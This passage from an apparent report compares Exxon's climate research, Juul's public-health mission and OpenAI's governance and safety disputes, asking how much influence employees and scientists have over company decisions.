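Shaw explained the purpose of the research in a letter to Exxon's research executives in December 1978. The company had to assess how the greenhouse effect might affect its business, and for that it needed scientists with enough standing to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". They could earn that standing by working on a problem that other scientists cared about. In November 1979 he called for "a very aggressive defensive program" of research because he thought legislation affecting the business had a good chance of passing. A 1980 memo proposed publicizing the work to win national recognition and noted that future public decisions could limit the burning of fossil fuels.

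Exxon's research was motivated by both idealism and self-interest. Harold Weinberg, one of Shaw's bosses, wrote of a project that would benefit mankind, and in 1980 Shaw supported a federal panel's view that it was time to consider ways to reduce emissions. But the company had a commercial reason to fund research for credibility only while it expected legislators to write rules soon and to listen to a company with real experts.

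For a time the plan worked. Shaw was the only industry representative at a 1980 conference on carbon dioxide policy held by a commission that Congress had set up, and an Energy Department official called Exxon's research a model for other companies. Exxon was paying for genuine science, but the programme was protecting the company's reputation before the tanker had produced any important results.

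### The models, the forecasts and the cuts

In 1980 Exxon hired Brian Flannery, a Harvard astronomer skilled in mathematical modelling, and at about the same time Andrew Callegari, a mathematician from New York University. Callegari took over from Shaw when the company switched from ocean measurements to computer models, which were cheaper. He brought in a former colleague, Martin Hoffert, as a consultant. Hoffert joined because he was already deeply worried about carbon dioxide, just as many AI safety researchers have joined AI companies because they were worried about AI.

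The researchers modeled how much extra heat the Earth would retain as carbon dioxide accumulated, and how far the slow warming of the oceans would delay the rise in temperature. Their results agreed with those of outside scientists. In September 1982 Roger Cohen, a research manager, reported a consensus that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the average temperature by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 1981 he had objected that a colleague's description of the early effects as "well short of catastrophic" might be too reassuring, because by 2030 the world could have committed itself to much worse effects in later decades.

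In November 1982 Marvin Glaser, an environmental manager, sent 15 executives and managers a 43-page primer on the greenhouse effect, for use only inside Exxon. It explained that preventing warming would take major reductions in fossil fuel use, and that the damage might be irreversible by the time anyone could measure it. But it argued that big changes in energy use would be premature, given the scientific uncertainty and the likely cost to the world's economies.

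Cohen warned that publishing the modelling results might attract press attention because of Exxon's main business, but recommended doing so as an ethical responsibility. Exxon let its researchers publish at least three peer-reviewed papers, so an article in The Conversation by management scholars who have studied corporate climate scientists is wrong to claim that the company never released the results.

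By then the programme was shrinking. An internal planning study in January 1981 had advised against expanding it, partly because government money seemed unlikely and there was "no near term threat of legislation to control CO2". In June 1982 A. M. Natkin, of the corporate science department, told Weinberg that that year's budget would fall immediately from $900,000 to $385,000, and the next year's to $150,000. Exxon cancelled the tanker project in 1982. It dismissed many climate researchers after oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, and its scientists published no peer-reviewed climate research from 1986 to 1990.

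Exxon seems to have cut the research budget because regulation looked distant and it wanted to save money. Natkin announced the cuts three months before Cohen reported the consensus and five months before Glaser sent out his primer, so Exxon was probably not shutting down research because the findings had become dangerous, as Philip Morris did with DeNoble's laboratory.

### From research to public doubt

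Regulation looked much closer in 1988. During a summer of drought and heat in North America, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) the same year. In August Joseph Carlson, a public affairs manager at Exxon, drafted a company position. He acknowledged that scientists agreed on the role of fossil fuels but advised Exxon to "emphasize the uncertainty".

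In 1989, Duane LeVine, Exxon's manager of science and strategy development, told the board that scientists generally expected warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C by the middle of the 21st century, with mostly harmful results. He also recommended telling the public that more research should come before regulation. Flannery wrote in a company newsletter that year that government action would affect Exxon sooner than climate change itself would. Once the scientists' forecasts had helped make regulation likely, the company had more to gain from doubt about the science than from a reputation for good research.

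Exxon became a leading member of the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions. Scientific American reported that Exxon helped create the group by 1989, while the Los Angeles Times reported that it joined in 1992. In 1997 Exxon's chairman, Lee Raymond, falsely told an oil industry congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier.

Little is documented about how Exxon moved from researching climate change to casting doubt on it. According to a WNYC Studios interview about the reporting, the documents leave a gap between 1986 and 1989. The interview suggested that managers interested in alternatives to crude oil had given way to others, including Raymond, who wanted to concentrate on oil. The scholars writing in The Conversation noted that top management had centralised strategy by then. One Exxon manager told them that policymakers could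 not ignore the company anyway, because "we are the big elephant at the table", which implies that it had little need of respected scientists to get a hearing.

Some of the researchers changed their views too. Flannery kept his job through the layoffs, became the company's chief scientist and was a prominent sceptic by the early 1990s. Cohen wrote in 2008 that he had found the case for man-made warming convincing while at Exxon but "flimsy" when he looked more closely. Either man may have changed his mind honestly. Hoffert, whose career never depended on Exxon, continued to defend the original results and criticised the company's campaign. Three people are too few to show that staying in a company changes what its scientists believe, but the pattern is consistent with co-optation.

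### How accurate the forecasts were

Exxon's early forecasts are now old enough to check. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these contained forecasts that gave both future temperatures and the gases causing the change, with 16 separate projections in total. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

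The researchers compared each projected rate of warming with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 in most cases. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference was within the margin of statistical error. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) passed. Several projections came from the same graph, drawn for high, medium and low emissions. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 per cent) passed. A second test allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions by comparing the warming with the amount of extra heat that the gases trapped. On that test, 12 of the 16 projections were accurate.

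| | ExxonMobil's projections | Academic and government projections |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projections | 16 | 18 |
| Years of publication | 1977–2003 | 1970–2007 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score, temperature over time | 67% | 69% |

The skill score compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. The projections Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's earliest projection, from Black's 1977 briefing, was the least accurate and predicted too much warming. In reports from 1979 to 1985, company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their middle estimate was 2000, and in 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected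 a human effect.

Supran and colleagues concluded that Exxon knew as much about warming as academic and government scientists did, but did not find that it knew more. Their study is strongest as evidence against the company's later public claims, such as Raymond's 1999 statement that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models.

### ExxonMobil's reply

Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, and the combined company denies that it misled anyone. Responding to the 2015 reporting, ExxonMobil (2015) accused activists of having "deliberately cherry-picked" employees' statements and ignored others recognising that the science was still developing. When the 2023 study appeared, according to Fortune (2023), a spokesman said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research had produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. He also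 told Michigan Public (2023) that critics had presented well-meant internal debates as a disinformation campaign. He cited a 2019 case that ExxonMobil had won in New York, but that case concerned what the company had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, so it did not settle whether the company had misled the public about the science.

The complaint about selection is partly fair when applied to the journalism. The reporters published several dozen documents out of thousands, and the most quotable lines have circulated without the cautious ones around them. In 1981 Shaw advised the head of research that there was enough time to study the problem before anyone had to correct it. In 1984 Callegari told colleagues that nobody had established that climate models were valid. But the same series quotes both men, and ExxonMobil did not dispute that the documents were authentic.

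The complaint is weaker against the 2023 study, because the researchers used every projection they could find in the available papers instead of choosing the alarming ones. They still had only the documents that had become public, and they had a stake in the dispute. Supran and Oreskes had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which had also backed the Columbia reporting, helped pay for the study, according to its funding note. However, anyone can repeat the comparison with the temperature record, so these connections cast less doubt on the numbers than on the language around them.

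The company replied that its scientists kept pace with the field, which is very close to what the study found. The two sides disagree about why executives went on to tell the public something different, and a list of peer-reviewed papers does not explain that. Decades after cutting the programme, the company still uses the researchers' work to defend its reputation.

### Why the findings changed so little

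Exxon's scientists could publish, brief senior executives and disagree with one another in writing, freedoms that most of the tobacco scientists lacked. They still had little leverage because their findings could not block any decision about the main business. An executive could accept everything in Glaser's primer and carry on as before, since Exxon needed nobody's approval, inside or outside the company, to go on selling oil. No regulator could demand the research or act on it, and there was no measured damage for which a state or an injured person could sue.

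The researchers' own forecasts also gave managers a reason to wait. The researchers expected that warming would not be detectable until about 2000, so an executive in 1982 could ask for more evidence without contradicting them. The Academy had already published the main warning, so an employee who resigned in protest might have embarrassed Exxon but would have told legislators little that was new.

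Management also controlled the money. Exxon set aside $900,000 for carbon dioxide research in 1982, about 0.15 per cent of a research and development budget of more than $600 million. The company could cut most of the carbon dioxide funding without reducing oil production.

The one notable exception was the Natuna gas field off Indonesia, which Exxon signed a contract to develop in 1980. The field contained far more carbon dioxide than methane, and Flannery and Callegari reported in 1984 that releasing the carbon dioxide would make Natuna the world's largest single source of it. The Indonesian government did not object to the release, but former employees said Exxon's directors repeatedly refused to proceed unless the company could dispose of the carbon dioxide affordably without harming the atmosphere. Exxon never found a way to do this, and the field was still undeveloped in 2015.

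Natuna is the best evidence that the research influenced the business, though it is hard to say how much. Some directors doubted the science and mainly feared bad publicity, and the project was difficult and expensive in any case. But it was a new project that needed the board's approval, and the board considered the scientists' calculations. Exxon also acted readily on climate science when doing so could protect its own operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *What Exxon knew about the Earth's melting Arctic* (2015), Exxon and its Canadian affiliate, Imperial Oil, used warming projections to plan their Arctic operations.

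### What differs at AI companies

Future harm and unfinished law do not by themselves distinguish AI from oil. Exxon's scientists also worked before the harm was visible and the law was settled, and this left them with little power. Two other differences between AI and oil matter more.

Exxon had been selling oil for decades before Black gave his briefing, and whole economies depended on it, whereas the founders of the main AI companies made their promises before they had much to sell. The advantage this gives their employees may shrink as the companies come to depend on sales, because managers will then have more to lose by acting on a warning.

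Exxon also did not need climate research, such as Flannery's models, to refine petrol. AI safety researchers work on the product itself, so outsiders can learn more from their public warnings than they would have from an Exxon scientist's. But safety research can also make a model more useful to customers, so a company may fund it without intending to slow down.

AI companies also release models one at a time, and each release requires a decision. In this respect, a new model is more like Natuna than like Exxon's existing oil business. Safety staff can influence that decision only if someone has to consider their findings before the release and management cannot drop this requirement when it becomes expensive.

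## Juul: a nicotine company founded on a health mission

Juul Labs, an e-cigarette maker in San Francisco, sold an addictive product, as the cigarette companies did, but its founders said they had started it to replace cigarettes. Philip Morris and Exxon disregarded their own scientists in large part to protect their existing businesses, but Juul had no older business to protect when it began. If a founding mission were enough to make a company act on warnings from its staff, Juul should have acted on them.

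### From a Stanford thesis to a start-up

James Monsees and Adam Bowen, both smokers and design students at Stanford, came up with the idea for Juul during a smoke break in 2004. In their thesis talk the next year, they discussed design for social change and asked whether it was "possible to make a safe cigarette", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Juul founders aimed for big tech glory and got Big Tobacco, instead* (2019). They also hoped to "take tobacco back to being a luxury good", as The Stanford Daily reported in *Juul founders call e-cigarette prototype “a luxury good” in 2005 thesis footage* (2019). Juul released the footage in February 2019, while under attack over teenage vaping, to show that it had always meant to help adult smokers.

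The founders' business plans were broader than that. *Contrary to public position, Juul founders wanted to attract former and non-smokers* (Glantz, 2024) quotes a 2006–07 plan for Ploom, a heated-tobacco product that preceded Juul. The plan listed former smokers as "a large potential market" and promised a new category of product "for smokers and non-smokers alike". Monsees told Congress in 2019 that the company had never wanted customers who did not already use nicotine. The plan undermines that claim, although it concerned an earlier product, and start-ups tend to describe the largest market they can. The founders may have sincerely wanted to replace cigarettes while also wanting to sell to everybody.

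By 2018 the mission was official. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Kevin Burns, then the chief executive, said that Juul existed to help the billion or so adults who smoke and that it hoped to eventually get rid of cigarettes.

### The 2015 launch

Smokers had mostly rejected earlier e-cigarettes, which delivered too little nicotine or tasted harsh. Juul's developers solved this by adding organic acids to the nicotine, an idea they found in old tobacco-company research and patents. The acids let users inhale a strong dose smoothly. Kirkham's November 2019 Reuters investigation, *Juul ignored evidence its electronic cigarette was hooking teens*, describes employees testing mixtures on themselves and on strangers taking smoke breaks. Some doses made the testers' hands shake.

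Smokers needed a strong dose, because a weak e-cigarette would not have replaced their cigarettes. But the same formula removed the harshness that puts many beginners off smoking, and some staff worried about this. Unlike a cigarette, a Juul does not burn out, and in 2014 the founders applied for a patent that covered ways to warn users or disable the device once they had taken a certain amount of nicotine. Chenyue Xing, a scientist who helped to patent the liquid, told Reuters that the developers had not wanted to release a product more addictive than those people already used. Juul never sold a device that limited the dose. The company declined to tell Reuters why, and Xing did not know.

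*Did Juul Lure Teenagers and Get 'Customers for Life'?* (Richtel and Kaplan, 2018) describes a board review of the launch campaign in early 2015, at which directors watched video clips of hip young people posing with the device. The campaign, "Vaporized", included billboards in Times Square, advertisements in *Vice* magazine, launch parties and free samples. Company leaders later said that they regretted some of this marketing but had aimed it at people from their mid-20s to their early 30s. *How Juul hooked a generation on nicotine*, a New York Times article reprinted by SEATCA, points out that this generation had historically low smoking rates. Even if the leaders' account is accurate, the company marketed a product meant for smokers to an age group in which relatively few people smoked.

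### The rise in teenage vaping

In the National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of American high school students who reported using an e-cigarette in the past 30 days rose from 11.7 per cent in 2017 to 27.5 per cent in 2019, according to *Consumption of JUUL vs. Other E-Cigarette Brands among U.S. E-Cigarette Users*. Among middle school students it rose from 3.3 to 10.5 per cent. In 2019, 59 per cent of the high school students who vaped named Juul as their usual brand.

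The high school figure fell to 11.3 per cent in 2021, but the survey had moved from classrooms to the internet during the pandemic, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The later decline is clearer, with teenage vaping at a ten-year low by May 2026, according to Associated Press' *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (2026).

Juul's customers also included many minors. In *The youth e-cigarette epidemic*, Kaplan, Cherukupalli and colleagues (2021) estimated from a national survey that 31 per cent of Juul users were aged 12 to 17. The survey ended in January 2018, before the steepest part of the rise in youth vaping.

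### What insiders asked for, and what changed

Almost as soon as the device went on sale, teenagers began calling the company to ask where they could buy more. A former manager told Kirkham that this started an argument among the company's leaders. Monsees, then chief executive, wanted immediate action to curb youth sales. Other directors replied that nobody could blame the company, because it did not intentionally advertise or sell to teenagers. The manager remembered that some people were troubled but many "had no problem with 500% year-over-year growth".

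This account comes from one anonymous witness, and Juul said that Monsees did not recall the debate. If it is accurate, a co-founder running the company could not get it to give up sales for its stated purpose, and an ordinary employee would have had even less influence.

Outsiders also warned the company. In *Juul disregarded early evidence it was hooking teens* (2019), Glantz includes his own warning to the founders in that evidence. Juul did try to associate itself with public health. According to *Examining JUUL’s role in the youth e-cigarette epidemic* by Koval, who ran the anti-tobacco group Truth Initiative, Juul used Stanford's teaching materials on preventing youth vaping until the university sent a cease-and-desist letter. In *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million* (2024), Glantz noted that the news site STAT had drawn on internal papers to report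 that two New York University professors who defended vaping had not disclosed ties to Juul.

Most of the changes that critics had wanted came after pressure from outside:

| What Juul did | When | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the minimum age on its own website to 21 and began monitoring shops | August–September 2017 | No government order; about two years after the reported internal debate |
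| Committed $30 million to preventing youth use | April 2018 | The FDA had announced a crackdown two days earlier |
| Put a nicotine warning on its packaging | 2018 | The FDA had required it |
| Ended its social media marketing | Autumn 2018 | The FDA was investigating whether it marketed to minors |
| Stopped advertising in the United States | September 2019 | Congress had held hearings in July |
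| Dropped mango, mint and other flavours | Late 2019 | The Trump administration had announced in September that it would remove flavoured e-cigarettes from the market |

Juul sometimes acted on its own, as its 2017 measures show, but those measures cost it little. Giving up the flavours was expensive because they brought in most of its sales, and Juul did so only when the government was about to force it to. A House Oversight Committee memo (2020) also records that a subcommittee chairman gave the FDA evidence that Juul had made illegal safety claims.

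### Altria's stake and the $2 billion

Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, first approached Juul in early 2018, offering to invest or to buy the company for about $5 billion. When the press reported the talks that November, employees protested on the company's internal messaging system. *Juul employees upset over possible Altria deal* (Axios, 2018) reports that some called it a "deal with the devil" and argued that it would contradict the company's mission, making it harder to keep and hire staff. Employees at AI companies are also supposed to have leverage because going against the mission would make it harder to keep and hire staff.

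Despite the protest, Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of Juul on 20 December, valuing the company at $38 billion. Altria would be able to appoint a third of Juul's directors once competition authorities cleared the purchase, according to *$12.8 Billion Minority Investment by Altria in JUUL* (2018) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented Juul.

Burns presented the sale as a way to "accelerate our mission", in a statement quoted in Gama's *USA*. His claim had some basis. TechYes (2018) reported that Altria agreed to promote Juul inside its own cigarette packs, and few other advertisements could have reached smokers so directly.

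Juul's staff were also to share a $2 billion bonus. Fortune's *Juul Employees Said to Get $2 Billion Bonus in Altria Deal* (2018) attributed the figure to one unnamed person and divided it by about 1,500 employees to get the commonly quoted average of $1.3 million each. That average is misleading because the company took account of how long people had worked there and how much stock they held, according to Fox Business' *After Altria deal, Juul employees to get $2B bonus*, so some would have received far more than others.

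The evidence that Altria's money bought off employees who objected to the deal is weak. Hypebeast's *JUUL Hits It Big With $12.8 Billion USD Investment from Altria* (2018) described the payout as a remedy for their mixed feelings, but companies often pay a dividend to stockholders when an investor buys in, and nobody seems to have published a count of the employees who resigned over Altria. The special retention bonuses that followed are better evidence of what management wanted, because they paid people to stay.

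BuzzFeed News' *Juul Employees Say "Morale Is At An All-Time Low"* (2020) describes the mood a year later. People had joined the company because they wanted to reduce smoking and because the pay was very high, and both reasons kept many of them there. In anonymous chats, a few employees said Juul had drifted from its mission, but many more worried about its falling value. One wrote that without more stock it would be "very difficult to stay".

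These complaints came from people willing to post, so they may not represent everyone. By late 2019 the staff had grown to about 4,000, so at least 2,500 had joined after the sale, knowing that Altria owned a large share. The company could outnumber its internal critics by hiring, without persuading any of them. It had also paid part of the bonus in stock, so employees lost money when bad news about teenagers lowered the company's value.

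The objectors had been right to worry about who would run the company. In September 2019 K. C. Crosthwaite, Altria's chief growth officer, replaced Burns as chief executive. Altria also did badly from the deal. By the end of 2019 it valued its stake at $4.2 billion, according to Fortune (2020), and it gave the stake up in 2023.

### Settlements and the FDA's change of mind

North Carolina was the first state to sue Juul over marketing to minors, and it settled for $40 million. The settlement made public roughly 4 million internal documents, according to the University of California, San Francisco (2024), which hosts them. Minnesota's settlement in 2023 added trial transcripts and 194 exhibits. States, cities, school districts and Native American tribes won more than $1.1 billion in total, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Authorization of JUUL is A Threat to Kids* (2026).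 Juul has paid roughly $3 billion when private lawsuits are included, according to the Associated Press' *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology*. The public could read Juul's files within about nine years of the launch, while the tobacco companies' files took more than four decades to become public after the 1953 meeting.

Under a 2009 American law, a company that wants to market a new tobacco product must show that the benefits to the whole population, including smokers who switch, outweigh the risks, including those to young people. Juul applied in July 2020. The FDA refused on 23 June 2022 because the company "lacked sufficient evidence", according to a letter from Senator Durbin's office (2025). The agency suspended the refusal twelve days later, withdrew it in June 2024, and authorised the device with tobacco and menthol pods on 17 July 2025.

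The evidence about smokers is the best argument for the company's mission. In an online randomised trial, about 18 per cent of smokers who used the tobacco-flavoured version switched to it completely. Juul also followed a group of users for two years and estimated that between 38.4 and 51.9 per cent had switched. FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025) compares this with published quitting rates of 5 to 6 per cent for smokers who try without help and 8 to 9 per cent for those using nicotine replacement such as patches. The agency estimated that Juul's added lifetime cancer risk was less than 5 per cent of that from a standard test cigarette.

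The two-year study probably exaggerates the effect. It was observational, so people who chose Juul may have been more eager to quit than other smokers, and the quitting rates came from separate research. But even the trial's lower figure would mean a large health benefit if it held up in ordinary use. Juul Labs (2025) claims that more than two million Americans have switched completely.

The FDA's reviewers also found that Juul was about as addictive as smokers' usual cigarettes. The company's mission relied on this, because it made Juul a plausible substitute for people who already smoked. But it also made non-smokers who took up Juul likely to become regular users. Whether Juul did more good than harm therefore depended on who bought it.

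Critics dispute the decision. Glantz (2025) says in *FDA ignores current science to give Juul a pass* that most of the research the reviewers cited was from before 2020. Donald Trump had also promised during his campaign to "save" vaping. But teenagers had largely moved to other brands by then. In the 2024 survey, only 3.2 per cent of young people who vaped named Juul as their usual brand. The FDA was judging a company with fewer flavours and tighter limits on marketing, so its approval does not vindicate what Juul did between 2015 and 2018. In August 2026 the FDA authorised a newer model, which users can choose to lock until an app has checked their age.

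### How the mission made warnings easier to dismiss

Juul's stated purpose attracted people who wanted fewer smokers, and it also made growth look good. If each device might replace a smoker's cigarettes, faster sales meant more lives saved. People make the same argument about growth at AI companies. But sales figures don't show whether a device went to an adult smoker or a schoolchild. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that a survey led by a Wells Fargo analyst had found that Juul was attracting new tobacco users rather than winning over smokers. A tobacco company would have welcomed that finding, but it directly challenged Juul's mission.

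The health mission also gave people at Juul an excuse. The directors who resisted Monsees reportedly pointed to the company's intentions, and people who believe they are running a health company can easily see teenage use as misuse that others are responsible for. Greed explains much of this conduct, and the former manager said company leaders knew that customers who start young are the most profitable. But greed does not explain why employees who cared about smokers went along with it for so long.

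Juul could have tested its belief by publishing the proportion of its customers who had never smoked and naming a level at which it would restrict sales. Its mission was unusually easy to measure, but much of the evidence emerged only through the FDA's application process. According to the Truth Initiative, Senator Dick Durbin said at a House hearing in July 2019, four years after the launch, that no clinical trial had shown that the devices helped adults to quit.

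### Where the comparison with AI companies is weak

None of these accounts of Juul discusses AI companies, so the comparison is this report's own and needs some caution. Juul was much smaller than today's leading AI companies and depended on one simple product, and most of its staff did not have jobs that involved looking for dangers. Its harm was also different, because nicotine addiction affects users one at a time and an annual survey could reveal the problem while there was still time to reduce it. A catastrophe caused by AI might not leave time to collect another year of data and respond.

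Juul also faced a regulator that already had the power to refuse its product, although the FDA used that power late and then reversed itself. No American agency can do the same to a new AI model. Juul changed under pressure from the FDA, Congress and the courts. Without such a regulator, AI staff who want similar changes have to bring about more of them themselves.

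## OpenAI: what a founding mission gave its staff, 2015–2026

Juul's founders described their health mission in a thesis talk, and later managers repeated it in press statements, neither of which employees could enforce. OpenAI's founders wrote their mission into legal documents and gave a board the job of carrying it out. OpenAI is therefore a better test of whether employees can enforce a written mission.

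### The mission on paper

When the founders incorporated OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, they declared that it would not operate for private gain and would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity. In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity and promised to reduce conflicts of interest among its staff and backers.

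OpenAI also promised that if another project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger. Few companies have promised to give up so much, but OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals qualified.

Donations soon fell short of the cost of computing power. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit's board, with legal agreements that put the mission ahead of profit. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. Employees now received a share of future profits as part of their pay, so they had a financial interest in the company's value as well as an interest in its purpose.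 The group who later founded Anthropic left OpenAI over the next two years.

Employees never had a right to enforce the mission. In the United States, state attorneys general oversee whether charities keep to their purpose, and a charity's directors can act on their own authority. A worried employee could quote the Charter in a meeting, but had to persuade a director or a public official to act.

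### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned on 21 November, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed him to keep his seat.

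The employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. The directors had also given staff no reason to trust their judgement, and Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign.

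Both sides appealed to the mission. The employees accused the directors of lacking care for "our mission and employees" and complained that they had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors' reading of the Charter was defensible, since OpenAI owed its duty to humanity and not to its own survival. But most of the people OpenAI had recruited with the Charter saw the remark as evidence against the board.

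It is also unclear whether the directors were defending safety. OpenAI's summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not release the full review. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the loss of trust was related to safety, because directors cannot oversee the risks if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

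This is still the clearest display of employee power at any AI company. Juul's staff complained about the Altria deal, but it went through anyway. OpenAI's staff could have left together for another employer within a week, and the company would have been worth little without them. They used that power against the board, which was responsible for the mission. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the dismissal could not last without the staff's consent.

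### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the team aimed to work out within four years how to do this for systems much more intelligent than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", spread over those four years. Computing power limits what AI researchers can attempt, and OpenAI's product teams wanted it too.

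The wording was loose. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI held in July 2023 would be a much smaller fraction of what it held two years later, and the company set no yearly schedule. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI never published figures showing how much computing power the team received.

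Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike had run a team that the company advertised as central to its purpose, and his strongest public move was to resign. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

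Departing employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

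Altman said that he had not known about the threat to employees' shares and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Victor DeNoble had waited a decade for a congressional committee to free him from his agreement with Philip Morris. OpenAI gave way faster because its current staff were angry and it was still trying to hire people who read Vox. But it did so only after Kokotajlo had been willing to lose his shares by refusing to sign.

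### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public purpose stated in its charter against shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have received shares and given up control. Because OpenAI was a charity registered in Delaware and based in California, the attorneys general of both states could object.

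Twelve former employees argued in a court filing in April 2025 that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, said he had come to see the Charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. In May, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The states accepted a revised plan that October.

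| | From 2019 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at up to 100 times for the first investors | No cap |
| Non-profit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, with a right to more if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Control of the business | The non-profit's board governed it directly | The non-profit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
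| Directors' duty | The mission comes before profit in everything | The mission alone counts on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance it against shareholders' interests |
| Power to stop a release | Lay with the non-profit's board | Lies with the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee |

The states preserved the part of the old arrangement that matters most to safety staff. A committee outside the company's own board can halt a model, and OpenAI made commitments to public officials who can sue. The cap had promised the public nearly all the profits of an extremely successful AI company, and the public lost that claim. The two boards were also less separate than they appear, because almost everyone on the non-profit's board initially sat on the company's board too.

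Employees gained no right to enforce any of this. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of a privately held public benefit corporation can sue over its public purpose. The former employees could supply arguments and testimony, much as William Farone did for the FDA, though it is hard to know how much they influenced the two attorneys general.

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued to enforce its original mission. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. By then he also owned a competitor, xAI. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, so the court did not decide whether the founders had broken a binding promise.

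### Paul Christiano joins the safety committee

Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, confirmed that he would serve on the Safety and Security Committee. According to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, and had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique made chatbots such as ChatGPT practical.

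He remained critical when he took the seat, writing that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three. He added that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they could verify.

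A company can benefit from such a person's reputation even if he attaches a disclaimer, as Philip Morris International did from Derek Yach's. But Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* reports that Christiano's committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the last word on whether OpenAI releases a model, whereas Yach had no say over cigarettes. In Philip Selznick's terms, Christiano's position is closer to informal co-optation than to a seat without power.

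Outsiders will struggle to tell how the committee uses that power. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent security incidents when Christiano joined. Christiano also advises the US government on testing AI models. He has agreed to stay out of the government's work on OpenAI and on model evaluations, so it loses some of his help in checking the company he now oversees.

### Paused training and a shelved model

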